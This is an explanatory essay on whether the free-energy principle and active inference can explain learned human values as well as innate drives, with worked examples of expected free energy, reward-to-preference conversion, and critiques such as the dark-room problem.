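# Can minimising free energy explain human values, or only innate drives?

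## What is free-energy minimisation, and what would it mean to ground a value in it?

The free-energy principle is a mathematical account of how living things persist in a changing environment. In its broadest form, it applies to anything that lasts. The neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London and his colleagues have developed it since the early 2000s, first as a theory of how the visual cortex interprets its input, then of the whole brain, and by about 2012 of every biological system. On this account, an organism persists by keeping its sensations close to those that its internal model of the world makes probable. It can do this by revising its beliefs or by acting to change its sensations. Friston and his collaborators derive perception, learning and action from this single requirement, which many people who work with the theory think underlies everything an organism wants.

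Thirst fits the idea well. Body fluids have to stay within narrow limits, an animal descended from survivors "expects" them to stay there, and drinking returns them to the expected range. A nurse's devotion to her work fits less obviously, since nursing doesn't keep any quantity in her own body within limits.

### Surprise and free energy

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, introduce the theory with a fish. A fish can survive only in a limited set of states, all of them in water, and being out of water is, in the theory's vocabulary, a "surprising" state for it. To use the word this way one needs a generative model, a probabilistic model of how an organism's sensations come about. Such a model has two parts. The prior assigns probabilities to the hidden causes before new evidence arrives, and the likelihood gives the probability of each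 sensation under each cause. Together they fix the probability p(o) of any observation o. The surprise of that observation is then

−ln p(o)

An observation with probability 0.9 carries 0.105 nats of surprise, and one with probability 0.001 carries 6.9 (the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* that surprise in this sense does not imply any conscious experience of it.

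For a model of any richness, an organism cannot compute p(o), because it would have to add up the probabilities of o under every combination of causes that the model allows. Variational free energy is a substitute that it can compute. Write q(s) for the organism's current belief about the hidden causes s, and p(s | o) for the belief that Bayes' rule would give it after the observation. Then

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

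D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so F can never fall below the surprise. This form of the equation still contains the quantities that the organism cannot compute. Da Costa and colleagues derive an equivalent form, the average under q of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s), which requires only the current belief and the generative model.

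An invented example shows how perception and action can each lower F. Suppose a person's model gives probability 0.9 to being well hydrated and 0.1 to being dehydrated. A dry mouth has probability 0.9 under dehydration and 0.1 otherwise, so its overall probability is 0.18 and its surprise is 1.71 nats. By Bayes' rule, the probability of dehydration given a dry mouth is 0.5. If the person keeps believing it is 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 and F is 2.08. Perception revises the belief to 0.5, which removes the divergence and lowers F to 1.71, the surprise itself. Further changes in belief cannot lower F, but the person can act to reduce the surprise by drinking, since a moist mouth has probability 0.82 under the same model and a surprise of only 0.20.

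If the 0.9 in the example is a forecast, it ought to change with experience. After a month in the desert, a good statistician would expect a dry mouth, and the surprise would fall without any drinking. The theory can explain drinking only if the expectation of being well hydrated doesn't adjust to experience in this way.

A prior resists revision when its precision is high. In the simplest models, precision is the inverse of a distribution's variance, and it sets how much weight a prediction or an error receives. If a prior centred on a body temperature of 37 °C has precision 4, and a reading of 38 °C has precision 1, the combined estimate is 37.2 °C. If the precisions are swapped, it is 37.8 °C. With a precise enough prior, the estimate hardly moves, and the organism must instead act on its body until the reading changes. Pezzulo and colleagues hold that highly precise priors can therefore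 encode an organism's "innate drives or goal states". Evolution supplies the drives, but the source of the other goals still needs to be explained.

The name "free energy" also misleads people. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, stress that variational free energy is not the free energy of thermodynamics, although the two formulas look alike. They treat it as an error measure, one of many possible measures with the same minimum, and compare minimising it to minimising a squared error relative to some reference value. Knowing that someone minimises the squared distance to a target does not tell us what the target is. Likewise, what an organism pursues has to come from its generative model, because minimisation alone cannot supply it.

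### Three theories that share their names

Writers in this field use several labels loosely. Sprevak (2024), in *Predictive coding I*, gives "predictive processing", "free energy minimisation" and "prediction error minimisation" as alternative names for predictive coding. Writers also disagree about which theory contains which. *Learned uncertainty*, a paper on anxiety, treats predictive processing as an application of the free-energy principle to the brain. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* treats active inference as one part of the predictive processing paradigm. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *predictive processing* reverses this order, describing active inference as a generalisation of predictive processing and the free-energy principle as a generalisation of active inference.

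The free-energy principle concerns any system that persists for some time and has a statistical boundary between itself and its environment, such as the skin. This boundary, called a Markov blanket, is the set of variables through which inside and outside influence each other. Given these assumptions, proponents argue, one can describe the states inside the boundary as encoding beliefs about the states outside, and changes in the internal states as reductions of free energy. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do given that they exist, whereas many biologists ask what things must do in order to exist. They call the principle "so simple that it is (almost) tautological".

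Active inference is the theory of perception, learning and action built on the free-energy principle. Da Costa and colleagues divide it into a principle that follows from assumptions about living systems and a process theory, which is a hypothesis about the computations a brain carries out. In the process theory, an agent perceives by lowering variational free energy. It chooses plans using a related score, expected free energy, which measures plans against a distribution of preferred outcomes.

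Predictive processing has a narrower subject than the free-energy principle and is less strictly defined. It holds that the brain predicts its input and works to reduce the errors, which one can believe without any opinion about bacteria or about persistence in general. Wiese and Metzinger's 2017 primer, *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, lists the free-energy principle twelfth among the features of predictive processing, and its abstract describes only the first seven as necessary.

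So an objection can refute one of these theories without refuting the others. If neuroscientists found that the cortex does not carry prediction errors, that would count against predictive processing but not against the free-energy principle. If mathematicians showed that real organisms rarely meet the principle's conditions on boundaries and persistence, that would undermine it as a claim about life, but the brain might still predict its input. Evidence that people choose by maximising reward in some way that expected free energy cannot reproduce would count against active inference as a process theory.

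### What would count as evidence

Proponents make mathematical, empirical and general claims about free energy. A mathematical claim, such as that free energy is an upper bound on surprise, can be settled by proof, without evidence about brains. Only experiments can settle empirical claims, such as that the mammalian visual system works by feeding back prediction errors, or that the body prepares for its needs by minimising free energy rather than by some form of learning from reward. General claims cover all brains or all organisms, and the best known is that every living system minimises free energy. These can sound like the theorems, and proponents sometimes move between the two without much warning. But a general claim about real organisms is true only if the empirical claims that follow from it are true. "Everything a person values serves to minimise free energy" is a general claim,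 so a theorem alone cannot establish it.

Friston and colleagues accept that the free-energy principle cannot be falsified as a mathematical statement. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball but can be used to calculate the ball's path once the particulars are filled in. In their view, testing becomes possible when a researcher commits to a specific generative model. Researchers disagree about whether active inference, as a process theory, is then specific enough to test. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some find its predictions too close to those of rival theories, but supports the view that it is falsifiable and cites recent attempts to distinguish it from competitors. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, similarly tried to separate the principle's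 distinctive predictions from those it shares with Bayesian inference and predictive coding.

A free-energy account of a value, such as a person's vocation, can be tested only once a researcher writes down a generative model of someone with that vocation and explains how that person acquired the model's priors.

### Drives, learned values and norms

A drive is an innate motivation tied to a bodily or basic emotional need. A learned value is a goal or standard that a person acquires through experience, teaching or reflection and pursues for its own sake. A cultural norm is a standard that members of a group expect one another to follow. A person may comply with a norm out of habit or fear of disapproval, and it becomes one of her own values only if she would follow it for its own sake. The word "prior" does not distinguish between these. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*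 defines priors as beliefs that may be previously learned or innate.

Learned plans are easy to mistake for learned values. Pezzulo and colleagues describe layered models in which the lower levels regulate the body by reflex and the higher levels do so by planning, such as buying water before a long run. The runner had to learn that shops sell water, but she buys it because she will be thirsty, so she has learned a means to an innate end.

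Any answer to the question of values has to cope with at least four cases:

- Thirst. Everyone has it, it concerns a quantity that the body must regulate, and natural selection is the obvious source.
- A vocation. A woman becomes a nurse and keeps nursing when someone offers her easier and better-paid work. Her sister, with much the same innate equipment, has no interest in it.
- A norm of politeness. Guests wait until everyone at the table has food before they start. Other societies manage with other rules, so biology can hardly dictate this one, and most people who follow it never chose it.
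- A hunger strike. A prisoner refuses food in support of a political demand and knows that she may die. Here a learned value defeats a drive, and it pushes the body towards just the sort of state that the fish has to avoid.

### Three things "ground" can mean

Proponents often speak of grounding. *The fetus/infant*, a 2026 paper on the bond between mother and infant, describes active inference as "grounding" action, perception and decision-making in the minimisation of free energy, and as applying at scales from subcellular to social. Grounding something can mean representing it in the formalism, explaining where it came from, or justifying it.

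Da Costa and colleagues observe that any scheme in which an agent optimises some objective can be recast as surprise minimisation, provided one specifies the optimal values as the agent's preferences. For example, a hunger striker's preferences can be written as a probability of 0.9 for the observation "I leave the plate untouched" and 0.001 for "I eat", so that refusing produces 0.105 nats of surprise and eating produces 6.9. Swapping the two probabilities gives the preferences of a contented dinner guest. Because the formalism fits both people so easily, it has not yet explained either. Gottwald and Braun distinguish models meant to show what an agent actually does while reasoning from "as if" models, which only arrive at a distribution that describes its behaviour. On an "as if" reading, the striker's 0.9 is an observer's summary of what she does, so it cannot also be the reason she does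 it.

Explaining a value in terms of free-energy minimisation does not justify it. Friston and his colleagues call their account "normative", which can be confusing, because they mean that it describes optimal inference and decision-making, in the sense of maximising the evidence for a model. This standard measures how well an agent does relative to the model it has. A torturer whose model makes torture probable can meet it as well as a nurse can, and the equation for F does not rank one model's preferences above the other's. A conclusion about what anyone ought to value requires an added premise about what ought to be, such as "living things ought to persist". The mathematics does not contain that premise, and the hunger striker denies that it should override everything else.

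Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the theory explains why people come to have the values they have, which critics doubt. Nearly everyone accepts that a modeller can write a nurse's vocation down as a prior, and few proponents claim that the equation makes nursing a good thing to do. But a model that starts with the vocation as a prior assumes it without explaining it. An explanation would have to start from priors that natural selection could have given the nurse, add her experiences, and show why minimising free energy led her to nursing rather than to whatever work made her days most predictable.

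## Where do an agent's goals enter the mathematics?

Variational free energy measures how well an agent's beliefs fit the observations it has already made. It cannot by itself rank plans, because the agent has not yet observed their results. Active inference therefore uses a second quantity, expected free energy, to compare possible futures. The agent's goals enter only one part of that quantity, as a probability distribution over states or outcomes called the preference distribution. The rest of the formula concerns what the agent expects to happen and what it could find out.

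### How an agent scores a plan

A plan (a "policy", in the literature) is a sequence of actions. The agent uses its generative model to predict where each plan would lead, gives the plan a score G, and favours plans with low scores. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, break down the score for a single future moment as follows:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

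The risk of a plan is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D[Q(s) ‖ C(s)], which measures how far Q(s) is from C(s). Q(s) is the distribution of states the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and C(s) is the preference distribution, which gives high probability to the states the agent wants to be in. Some modellers define preferences over observations instead of states, but the formula has the same structure.

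Ambiguity is the agent's average uncertainty about what it will observe, given the states it expects to be in. Suppose a forager can search in an open field or a dark wood. The chance of food is the same in both, and the forager prefers neither place. In the field, each state produces one sight with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so the uncertainty is 0.33 nats. In the wood, both sights are equally likely whatever the state, so the uncertainty is 0.69 nats. The field therefore scores better by 0.37 nats. Da Costa and colleagues give switching on a light in the dark as an example of reducing ambiguity.

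Novelty is the amount the agent expects to learn about how its environment works. Torresan and colleagues include two novelty terms, one for what each state looks like and one for what each action does. If the forager thinks a new patch is equally likely to yield food at any rate from 0 to 1, it should learn 0.19 nats on average from one visit. It should learn only about 0.005 nats from another visit to a patch it has tried a hundred times. The formula subtracts novelty, so the chance to learn improves a plan's score.

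Ambiguity and novelty determine a plan's epistemic value, the part of its score that comes from information. Two foragers with the same beliefs assign the same ambiguity and novelty to any plan, even if one wants to eat and the other wants to fast. These terms make both foragers curious, but only their preferences, C(s), distinguish their goals. Da Costa and colleagues show this by deleting parts of the formula. An agent without preferences only gathers information, while one without the epistemic terms maximises expected utility, as in standard economics.

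### Eating and fasting with the same equation

Suppose an animal will end the day either fed or unfed, and its preference distribution gives these states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It knows the odds of finding food and can always tell whether it is fed, so ambiguity and novelty are both zero and G is just the risk. If it forages, it predicts a probability of 0.8 of being fed. If it stays put, it predicts 0.1. The risks are

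foraging: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04 nats

staying put: 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76 nats

Active inference models usually give each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G), which here makes foraging about 85 per cent likely.

If we swap the preferences, so that the animal gives probability 0.9 to being unfed, foraging has a risk of 1.36 nats. Staying put has a risk of 0, because it leads to exactly the preferred distribution. The animal now stays put with a probability of about 80 per cent. The equation, the rule for choosing and the animal's beliefs about food are the same as before, so the change in behaviour comes entirely from the preferences.

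Adding a third plan, a meal that is certain, gives a less obvious result.

| Plan | Predicted fed / unfed | Risk if it prefers 0.9 fed | Risk if it prefers 0.9 unfed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Stay put | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Take a certain meal | 1 / 0 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The animal that prefers being fed scores foraging better than the certain meal. This follows from the definition of risk, under which the animal tries to match a target distribution rather than make being fed as probable as possible. In that distribution it is fed with probability 0.9, and a success rate of 0.8 is closer to that than a success rate of 1. Whether an agent with such a target behaves like one that maximises something depends on how extreme the target is.

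### Converting utility into preference

Economists and researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents through reward, describe a goal by giving each state s a number R(s), its utility or reward. To express the same goal in active inference, one needs a preference distribution that makes low risk go with high average reward. Risk contains the average of −ln C(s), so ln C(s) has to rise in a straight line with R(s):

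ln C(s) = βR(s) − ln Z

Taking the exponential of both sides gives

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z

The preference for a state is thus proportional to the exponential of its utility. Z is the sum of exp(βR(s)) over all states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number β sets how strongly the agent cares about reward. Substituting this into the definition of risk gives

risk = ln Z − β × (expected reward) − (entropy of Q)

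Since Z is the same for every plan, the agent minimises risk by maximising the entropy of its predictions plus β times the expected reward. Entropy measures how widely the predictions are spread.

This explains why the animal preferred foraging to the certain meal. If being fed has a reward of 1 and being unfed a reward of 0, preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to β = ln 9, or about 2.2. The certain meal raises the probability of being fed by 0.2, which adds 0.44 nats, but it loses the 0.50 nats of entropy that foraging has. Doubling β changes the preferences to 0.988 and 0.012 and raises the gain to 0.88 nats, so the animal takes the certain meal. The animal switches when its preference for being fed reaches about 0.92.

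One can also convert any preference distribution without zeros back into utilities, as ln C(s)/β, up to an added constant that doesn't affect any choice. With β set to 1, the hunger striker from the previous section, who gave probability 0.9 to an untouched plate and 0.001 to eating, values the first outcome 6.8 units above the second. The conversion applies to her as easily as to the foraging animal, but in both cases someone must first supply either the utilities or the preferences.

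### When active inference amounts to maximising reward

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) use this conversion to work out when an active inference agent chooses as a reward maximiser would. They assume the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states carry reward. They then let β grow without limit, so the preference distribution puts all its probability on the states with the highest reward. In that limit, any plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans tie, the agent picks the one that leaves the most options open.

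The result for plans is not enough when an agent can change its plan along the way. The paper's standard is Bellman optimality, which requires the highest expected reward from every state and at every time. The standard active inference scheme meets it only when the agent plans just one step ahead. Suppose a forager can walk to a bush that has berries 70 per cent of the time, or to a fork where berries lie down one of two equally likely paths. At the fork, it can see which path has the berries, so going there and then choosing a path guarantees berries. But the standard scheme scores fixed sequences such as "fork, then left", each of which succeeds half the time, so the forager goes to the bush.

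A newer version called sophisticated inference fixes this. It works backwards from the last step, assuming at each earlier step that the agent will choose well afterwards, whatever state it reaches. In the same limit, this is identical to backward induction and is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. When the agent cannot observe its state directly, both results also require it to infer that state exactly. Da Costa and colleagues note that in practice sophisticated inference generally relies on approximations, so the reward it obtains depends on how good they are.

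Whether people maximise reward or minimise expected free energy is an open empirical question, as Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge. They cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open in ways that pure reward maximisation does not capture. If that evidence holds up, it favours expected free energy as a description of how people pursue their goals. It does little to explain where the goals come from, because both theories start from a goal that the modeller has supplied. In their appendix, Da Costa and colleagues accept that an agent's preferences completely determine its behaviour in active inference, and that one can read the logarithm of a prior as a reward function, or the reverse.

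The appendix also describes how an agent can learn about reward. The modeller treats reward as something the agent observes, makes that observation the preferred one, and lets the agent count how often each state produces it. The agent learns where the reward is, much as the runner in the previous section learned that shops sell water, but the observation it prefers stays the same.

### What the complete class theorem adds

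Utility conversion starts from a known goal, but an observer of people or animals usually has to infer goals from behaviour. For this, proponents often cite the complete class theorem, a result from statistics that goes back to Abraham Wald's work in 1947 and that Lawrence Brown extended in 1981. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) gives the version that active inference researchers use: for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal.

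That wording is looser than the theorem in statistical decision theory, which usually concerns admissible decision rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. If someone who always prefers more money to less burns a banknote, no belief about the world will make the burning optimal. To rationalise it, a modeller has to change the preferences too. But active inference allows modellers to choose both beliefs and preferences, so the restriction hardly limits them.

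The theorem means that opposite preferences can explain the same behaviour, provided one adjusts the beliefs to match. The animal that stays put may prefer to be unfed, or it may want food as much as any other animal but think foraging is hopeless. Suppose its preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to being fed, and it believes that foraging would succeed with a probability of only 0.05. Foraging then has a risk of 1.99 nats, while staying put still has a risk of 1.76, so the animal stays where it is.

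In practice, this makes it hard to tell why the nurse turns down an easier and better-paid job. She may value nursing for its own sake, or she may want comfort and money but expect the new job to disappoint her. A single refusal fits both models. An observer could try to tell them apart by changing her beliefs, perhaps through a trial month in the new job, and seeing whether she still refuses. That is ordinary psychology, and it works only to the extent that the observer can find out what she believes without inferring it from that choice.

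*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* goes further, arguing that no one can settle whether such a description is true of a system's internal processes, because a boundary hides them and scientists can only infer them from what goes in and what comes out. It notes that much of neuroscience is an attempt to see past that boundary with brain imaging and electrical recordings. Still, if several combinations of belief and preference fit a person's behaviour equally well, the fit of any one is weak evidence that she has those preferences, and weaker evidence about how she came to have them.

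### Four ways to give an agent the same goal

In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues tested how much the choice of preference distribution matters, which they say the literature has hardly examined. They put simulated agents in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid with no obstacles and gave them the goal of reaching the bottom right corner. The agents could see which tile they were on, but they had to learn what their actions did. They had no record of their past actions and inferred them from their observations.

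The agents' preferences encoded this goal in four ways, since they could be hard or soft and could be set with or without "goal shaping". A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft preference spreads it over the tiles according to their distance from the target. With goal shaping, the agent has a different preference distribution for each step, and these trace a route through intermediate tiles. Without it, the agent applies a single distribution, centred on the final tile, at every step.

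Ten agents of each of the four types trained over 200 episodes of five steps. An agent that plans four moves ahead, with four directions available each time, has 256 plans to compare. Six of these reach the goal, one for each order of two moves down and two to the right.

| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All 10 agents reach the goal in every episode from episode 8 onwards |
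| Soft, with goal shaping | Slower to learn, and success falls below 100 per cent in several episodes even after episode 17 |
| Soft, without goal shaping | Sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60 per cent of agents succeed in most episodes; 15 per cent of time at the goal |
| Hard, without goal shaping | Similar, with a smaller drop around episode 50; 14.2 per cent of time at the goal |

The last two percentages seem to be shares of all time steps, which would explain why they are so much lower than the success rates. An agent needs four moves to reach the goal, so it can be there for at most one step in five. If so, 15 per cent corresponds to reaching the goal in about three quarters of episodes. The gap between soft and hard preferences in this condition is small, and with only 10 agents of each type it may be due to chance.

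The agents without goal shaping often scored plans that fail better than plans that succeed, because of the way risk treats uncertainty. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.92 to the goal tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. A plan that it knows will work spends three steps on other tiles before reaching the goal. Each of those steps adds 4.61 nats, for a total risk of 13.9 nats. If the agent has hardly tried a plan, it may regard every tile as equally likely at every step. Each step then adds only 1.91 nats, or 7.6 in total, so the unfamiliar plan has the lower risk. A second part of the calculation counts against such plans, but it doesn't always outweigh this advantage. The agents still mostly succeeded, because they chose each move by adding up its probability across all 256 plans rather than following the single best one.

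One disadvantage of goal shaping was that agents with it settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents without it eventually found all six routes, which Torresan and colleagues suggest might make them more robust if something blocked a path, though they did not test this.

The nine-tile grid experiment shows clearly what the preference distribution does, though it reveals little about how people plan. All four types of agent minimised free energy in the same environment, and their behaviour differed because of the preferences the researchers gave them. Torresan and colleagues say that researchers generally have to specify these preferences in advance, because active inference agents usually cannot learn what they should do, although they cite two attempts to change that. They compare the task to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning, where goal shaping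 also has a close equivalent. In their view, it does not follow that goal-directed behaviour emerges from free-energy minimisation alone.

### Merging the model of the world with the desired distribution

Gottwald and Braun raise a related objection about the step before minimising starts. An active inference agent needs a model of how the world works and a distribution that describes how it would like the world to turn out. Ordinary Bayesian inference fits beliefs to the model, given the evidence. Active inference merges the model and the desired distribution into a single reference function and fits beliefs about states and actions to that. Gottwald and Braun argue that there is more than one way to merge them, and that first principles do not determine which is right.

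Gottwald and Braun describe two main methods of including an agent's goals. The more popular one builds expected free energy into the prior probability of each action. The other multiplies the model's predictions by the desired distribution, which they show to be a version of an existing machine learning technique called control as inference. In the example of the hungry animal, the second method scores a plan by multiplying each outcome's predicted probability by its desired probability and adding the results. The certain meal gets 0.9, foraging 0.74 and staying put 0.18, and here a higher score is better. The animal now takes the certain meal, whereas under expected free energy it preferred to forage. The modeller has changed only how the animal's beliefs and preferences are combined. Gottwald and Braun also found large differences between the proposals in their own grid simulations.

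Gottwald and Braun also question whether the popular method has a single objective. Its reference function depends on the agent's beliefs about the future, so the function changes with those beliefs. Modellers generally deal with this by minimising one free energy for perception and another for the choice of action. Gottwald and Braun regard this separation as a design choice that variational inference doesn't require. Da Costa and colleagues themselves write of "two complementary objective functions" in their general account of discrete active inference. This complicates the claim that one quantity underlies everything an organism does, even before values are considered.

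Proponents see the merger as an advantage. In their paper on reward, Da Costa and colleagues argue that active inference brings perception, learning, decision-making and movement under one objective, and that exploration follows naturally from it. In reinforcement learning, researchers often add a bonus for exploration by hand. Da Costa and colleagues are arguing against reinforcement learning and do not address Gottwald and Braun, but their argument is the best answer proponents have. If an agent measures both food and information in nats, it can weigh them against each other without a separate rule.

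The advantage is real, but the modeller still sets the weight given to information by choosing how strong the preferences are. Suppose the forager can return to its usual patch, where it expects food with probability 0.8, or try the new patch, where it expects food with probability 0.5 and would gain 0.19 nats of novelty. It chooses the patch with the lower score. With preferences of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food, the usual patch scores 0.04 and the new one 0.32, so it returns to the usual patch. With preferences of 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are 0.09 and −0.17, so it tries the new one. Gottwald and Braun add that using a single function for perception and action is not mysterious, since the underlying model already contains the variables for both. They also note that one can infer which action to take without using free energy.

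Combining beliefs and desires in a single function is also a disadvantage for a theory of values. People revise their beliefs when the evidence goes against them, but they don't usually stop wanting something just because they lack it. If both are in the same function, saying that a nurse "updated her priors" could mean that she learned how tiring the work is or that she no longer wants to do it. An account of learned values has to distinguish these, because only the second is a change in what she values.

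### Why representing a goal does not explain it

Active inference can represent nearly any goal. If someone can describe a goal by assigning rewards to states, the exponential formula turns it into a preference distribution. Goals that depend on the past, such as keeping a promise, only need states that include what the agent did before. But the usual distributions give every outcome a probability above zero, so they can only approximate an absolute prohibition. The agent's model must also have a variable for the thing it values. A nurse cannot prefer that her patients are at ease unless her model distinguishes patients who are at ease from those who are not. Da Costa and colleagues say that researchers still need better methods for learning the structure of such models.

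This flexibility lets a modeller describe the nurse, the polite guest and the hunger striker in the same terms. (Whether it also makes the theory empty is a separate question, discussed later.) But the formula for expected free energy takes the preference distribution as an input, so writing a goal into that distribution does not explain why the agent has the goal.

In their general account, Da Costa and colleagues make one suggestion about what fixes an agent's preferences. After a disturbance, a system that persists returns to a characteristic distribution of states, and they identify this distribution with what the system prefers. This works well for body temperature. A person with a fever usually returns to about 37 °C, and it is reasonable to say that her body "prefers" that temperature. It works less well for a vocation, because the nurse who reliably returns to the ward on Monday returns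 just as reliably to the traffic on the way there, which she doesn't value. Even if one could separate the ward from the traffic, the distribution would only describe where she tends to be, and wouldn't explain why her sister tends to be somewhere else.

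## Why would an agent that minimises surprise want anything?

A dark, silent room is about as predictable as a place can be, because someone sitting in it will continue to see and hear nothing. If organisms act only to keep surprise low, they ought to look for such rooms and stay in them. Critics of the free-energy principle call this the dark-room problem. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces it to a 1992 footnote by the mathematician David Mumford, who wrote that the cortex strives for perfect prediction of the world and compared that state to Nirvana. Mumford didn't mean this as an objection, but his comparison shows what is odd about the idea, since few people seek a state in which nothing surprises them, and most who do need effort to reach it.

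In the models of the previous section, the modeller gives the agent its preferences. The dark-room problem concerns the more ambitious idea that an agent could function by prediction alone, without wanting anything.

### Surprise depends on the model

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston answers that the objection confuses two quantities. The entropy of an agent's sensations, H(s), depends only on how varied they are, and a dark room makes it very low. The average surprise, H(s | m), also depends on the model m that the agent uses to predict its sensations.

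An invented case shows how entropy and surprise can differ. Suppose a woman's model gives darkness and silence a probability of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 equally among ten scenes of ordinary street life. In a dark, silent room her sensations never vary, so their entropy is zero, but every moment carries 4.61 nats of surprise. In the street, where the ten scenes occur equally often, the entropy is 2.30 nats and the average surprise is 2.31. She leaves the room because the street, though more varied, is less surprising to her. A cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99 would experience only 0.01 nats of surprise in the room and could stay. Friston points out that such animals exist.

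Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, conclude that the dark room problem comes from misunderstanding the word "surprise". Thornton, in the 2012 conversation, is less satisfied. If theorists may credit an agent with any model they like, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the claim that agents minimise surprise becomes true by definition. If they allow no model and count only the raw frequencies of sensations, the claim is no longer true by definition, but it predicts that animals will behave very stupidly.

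Friston accepts the first half of this. He says that dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and that the tautology is deliberate. He compares it to the one in natural selection, where an organism exists because it is fit and counts as fit because it exists.

Clark agrees with Friston about the dark room but worries that the account is too accommodating, because many ways of life are compatible with low surprise. Schooling, accident and surroundings that earlier generations designed also shape adult human minds. Clark thinks it is an empirical question how much of such a mind follows directly from the principle and how much from that history. A nurse's vocation, for example, might come mostly from the history.

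### Several problems under one name

People who argue about the dark room are often arguing about different things. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) distinguishes several related worries and names each one.

The negative problem is the original puzzle that minimising surprise seems to mean minimising stimulation. Friston's reply deals with it. The positive problem is that even an agent with a suitable model might lead a very dull life. It would leave the room for its usual surroundings and do what it usually does there, with little play or exploration and no desire for windfalls. The triviality problem arises when a theorist answers the positive problem by adding expectations of play, exploration and windfalls to the model, because it is then hard to think of any behaviour that the theory would exclude.

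Keeping the negative and positive problems apart helps with newer versions of the dispute. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the dark-room objection in a recent book and concludes that there is more to life than reducing surprise. A review of the textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replies that surprise is always relative to a model. This answers the negative problem well, but Godfrey-Smith's conclusion is at least as much about the positive one.

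Sims takes his examples of the positive problem from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who asked in 2012 whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be an unusual state for her. Sims replies that she takes the ticket because a deeper expectation, such as having enough to eat, outranks her expectation of staying poor. This is plausible, but it relies on money being a means to food. If she then gives the money to a donkey sanctuary, the expectation of having enough to eat doesn't explain the gift, and a theorist has to find another expectation that does.

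Sims also suggests that the brain might have a separate mechanism that seeks reward without a model and without regard to surprise, which would avoid all of these problems. Such an agent would leave the dark room because the rewards are elsewhere. But the theory was attractive because a single process was supposed to explain perception and action, and Sims doubts that many of its supporters would give that up. The alternative is to rely on innate expectations, but if the brain merely represents them, he finds it unclear why they don't change when experience contradicts them. He thinks the answer may lie in treating the rest of the body as part of the model, since a metabolism doesn't revise itself when food is short.

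### Klein's argument

Klein's objection begins with most people's first response to the dark room, which is that the woman would get hungry and go out to eat. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes Klein's answer that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: it gets worse, and then one dies. If she predicts this correctly, she makes no prediction error, so error cannot be what sends her out to eat.

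A proponent will say that a hungry person also has a very precise expectation of being fed, which no amount of hunger can revise. That would explain why she goes to the kitchen. But people stop acting on an expectation such as "I drink when I am thirsty" when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are keeping a religious fast or have begun a hunger strike. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) summarise this difficulty, which Klein developed further in 2020, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. The prediction must resist revision to explain action, but it must also be open to revision to explain how people learn that something is no longer worth doing.

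Building exceptions into the prediction, such as "I drink when I am thirsty, unless the water is unsafe or today is a fast day", has two problems. The exceptions combine, so thirty circumstances that may or may not hold give over a billion combinations in which an agent might need to know whether to drink. And if the prediction cannot be revised, its exceptions must be there from the start, but people have to learn about fast days.

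A proponent could object that a good model would derive the exceptions from a few general expectations instead of storing each one. An expectation of staying alive, for instance, would cover unsafe water. Sun and Firestone anticipate a similar objection and reply that "don't die" is not a policy anyone can follow, because it does not specify what to do. An expectation of staying alive would also wrongly predict that the hunger striker eats.

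This helps explain why Klein holds that the solutions offered within predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. Simple predictions don't match people's behaviour, and predictions detailed enough to match it require more computation than a brain can manage. The task is easier for an agent with desires, who can stop wanting the tap water when she learns that it is contaminated and leave her other beliefs as they were.

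In an unpublished letter of June 2020, Klein adds an argument about speed. In the standard version of predictive processing, the brain's lower levels send up only the errors in the predictions they receive. If you find an elephant in your living room and the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, your brain needs many guesses to arrive at "elephant". Such a delay would be dangerous if the animal were a lion. If the signal is detailed enough to identify the elephant at once, the brain might as well have sent the full picture. Klein grants that such schemes work well for particular jobs, including some kinds of motor control, but argues that a model can reproduce what people do without being the mechanism by which they do it.

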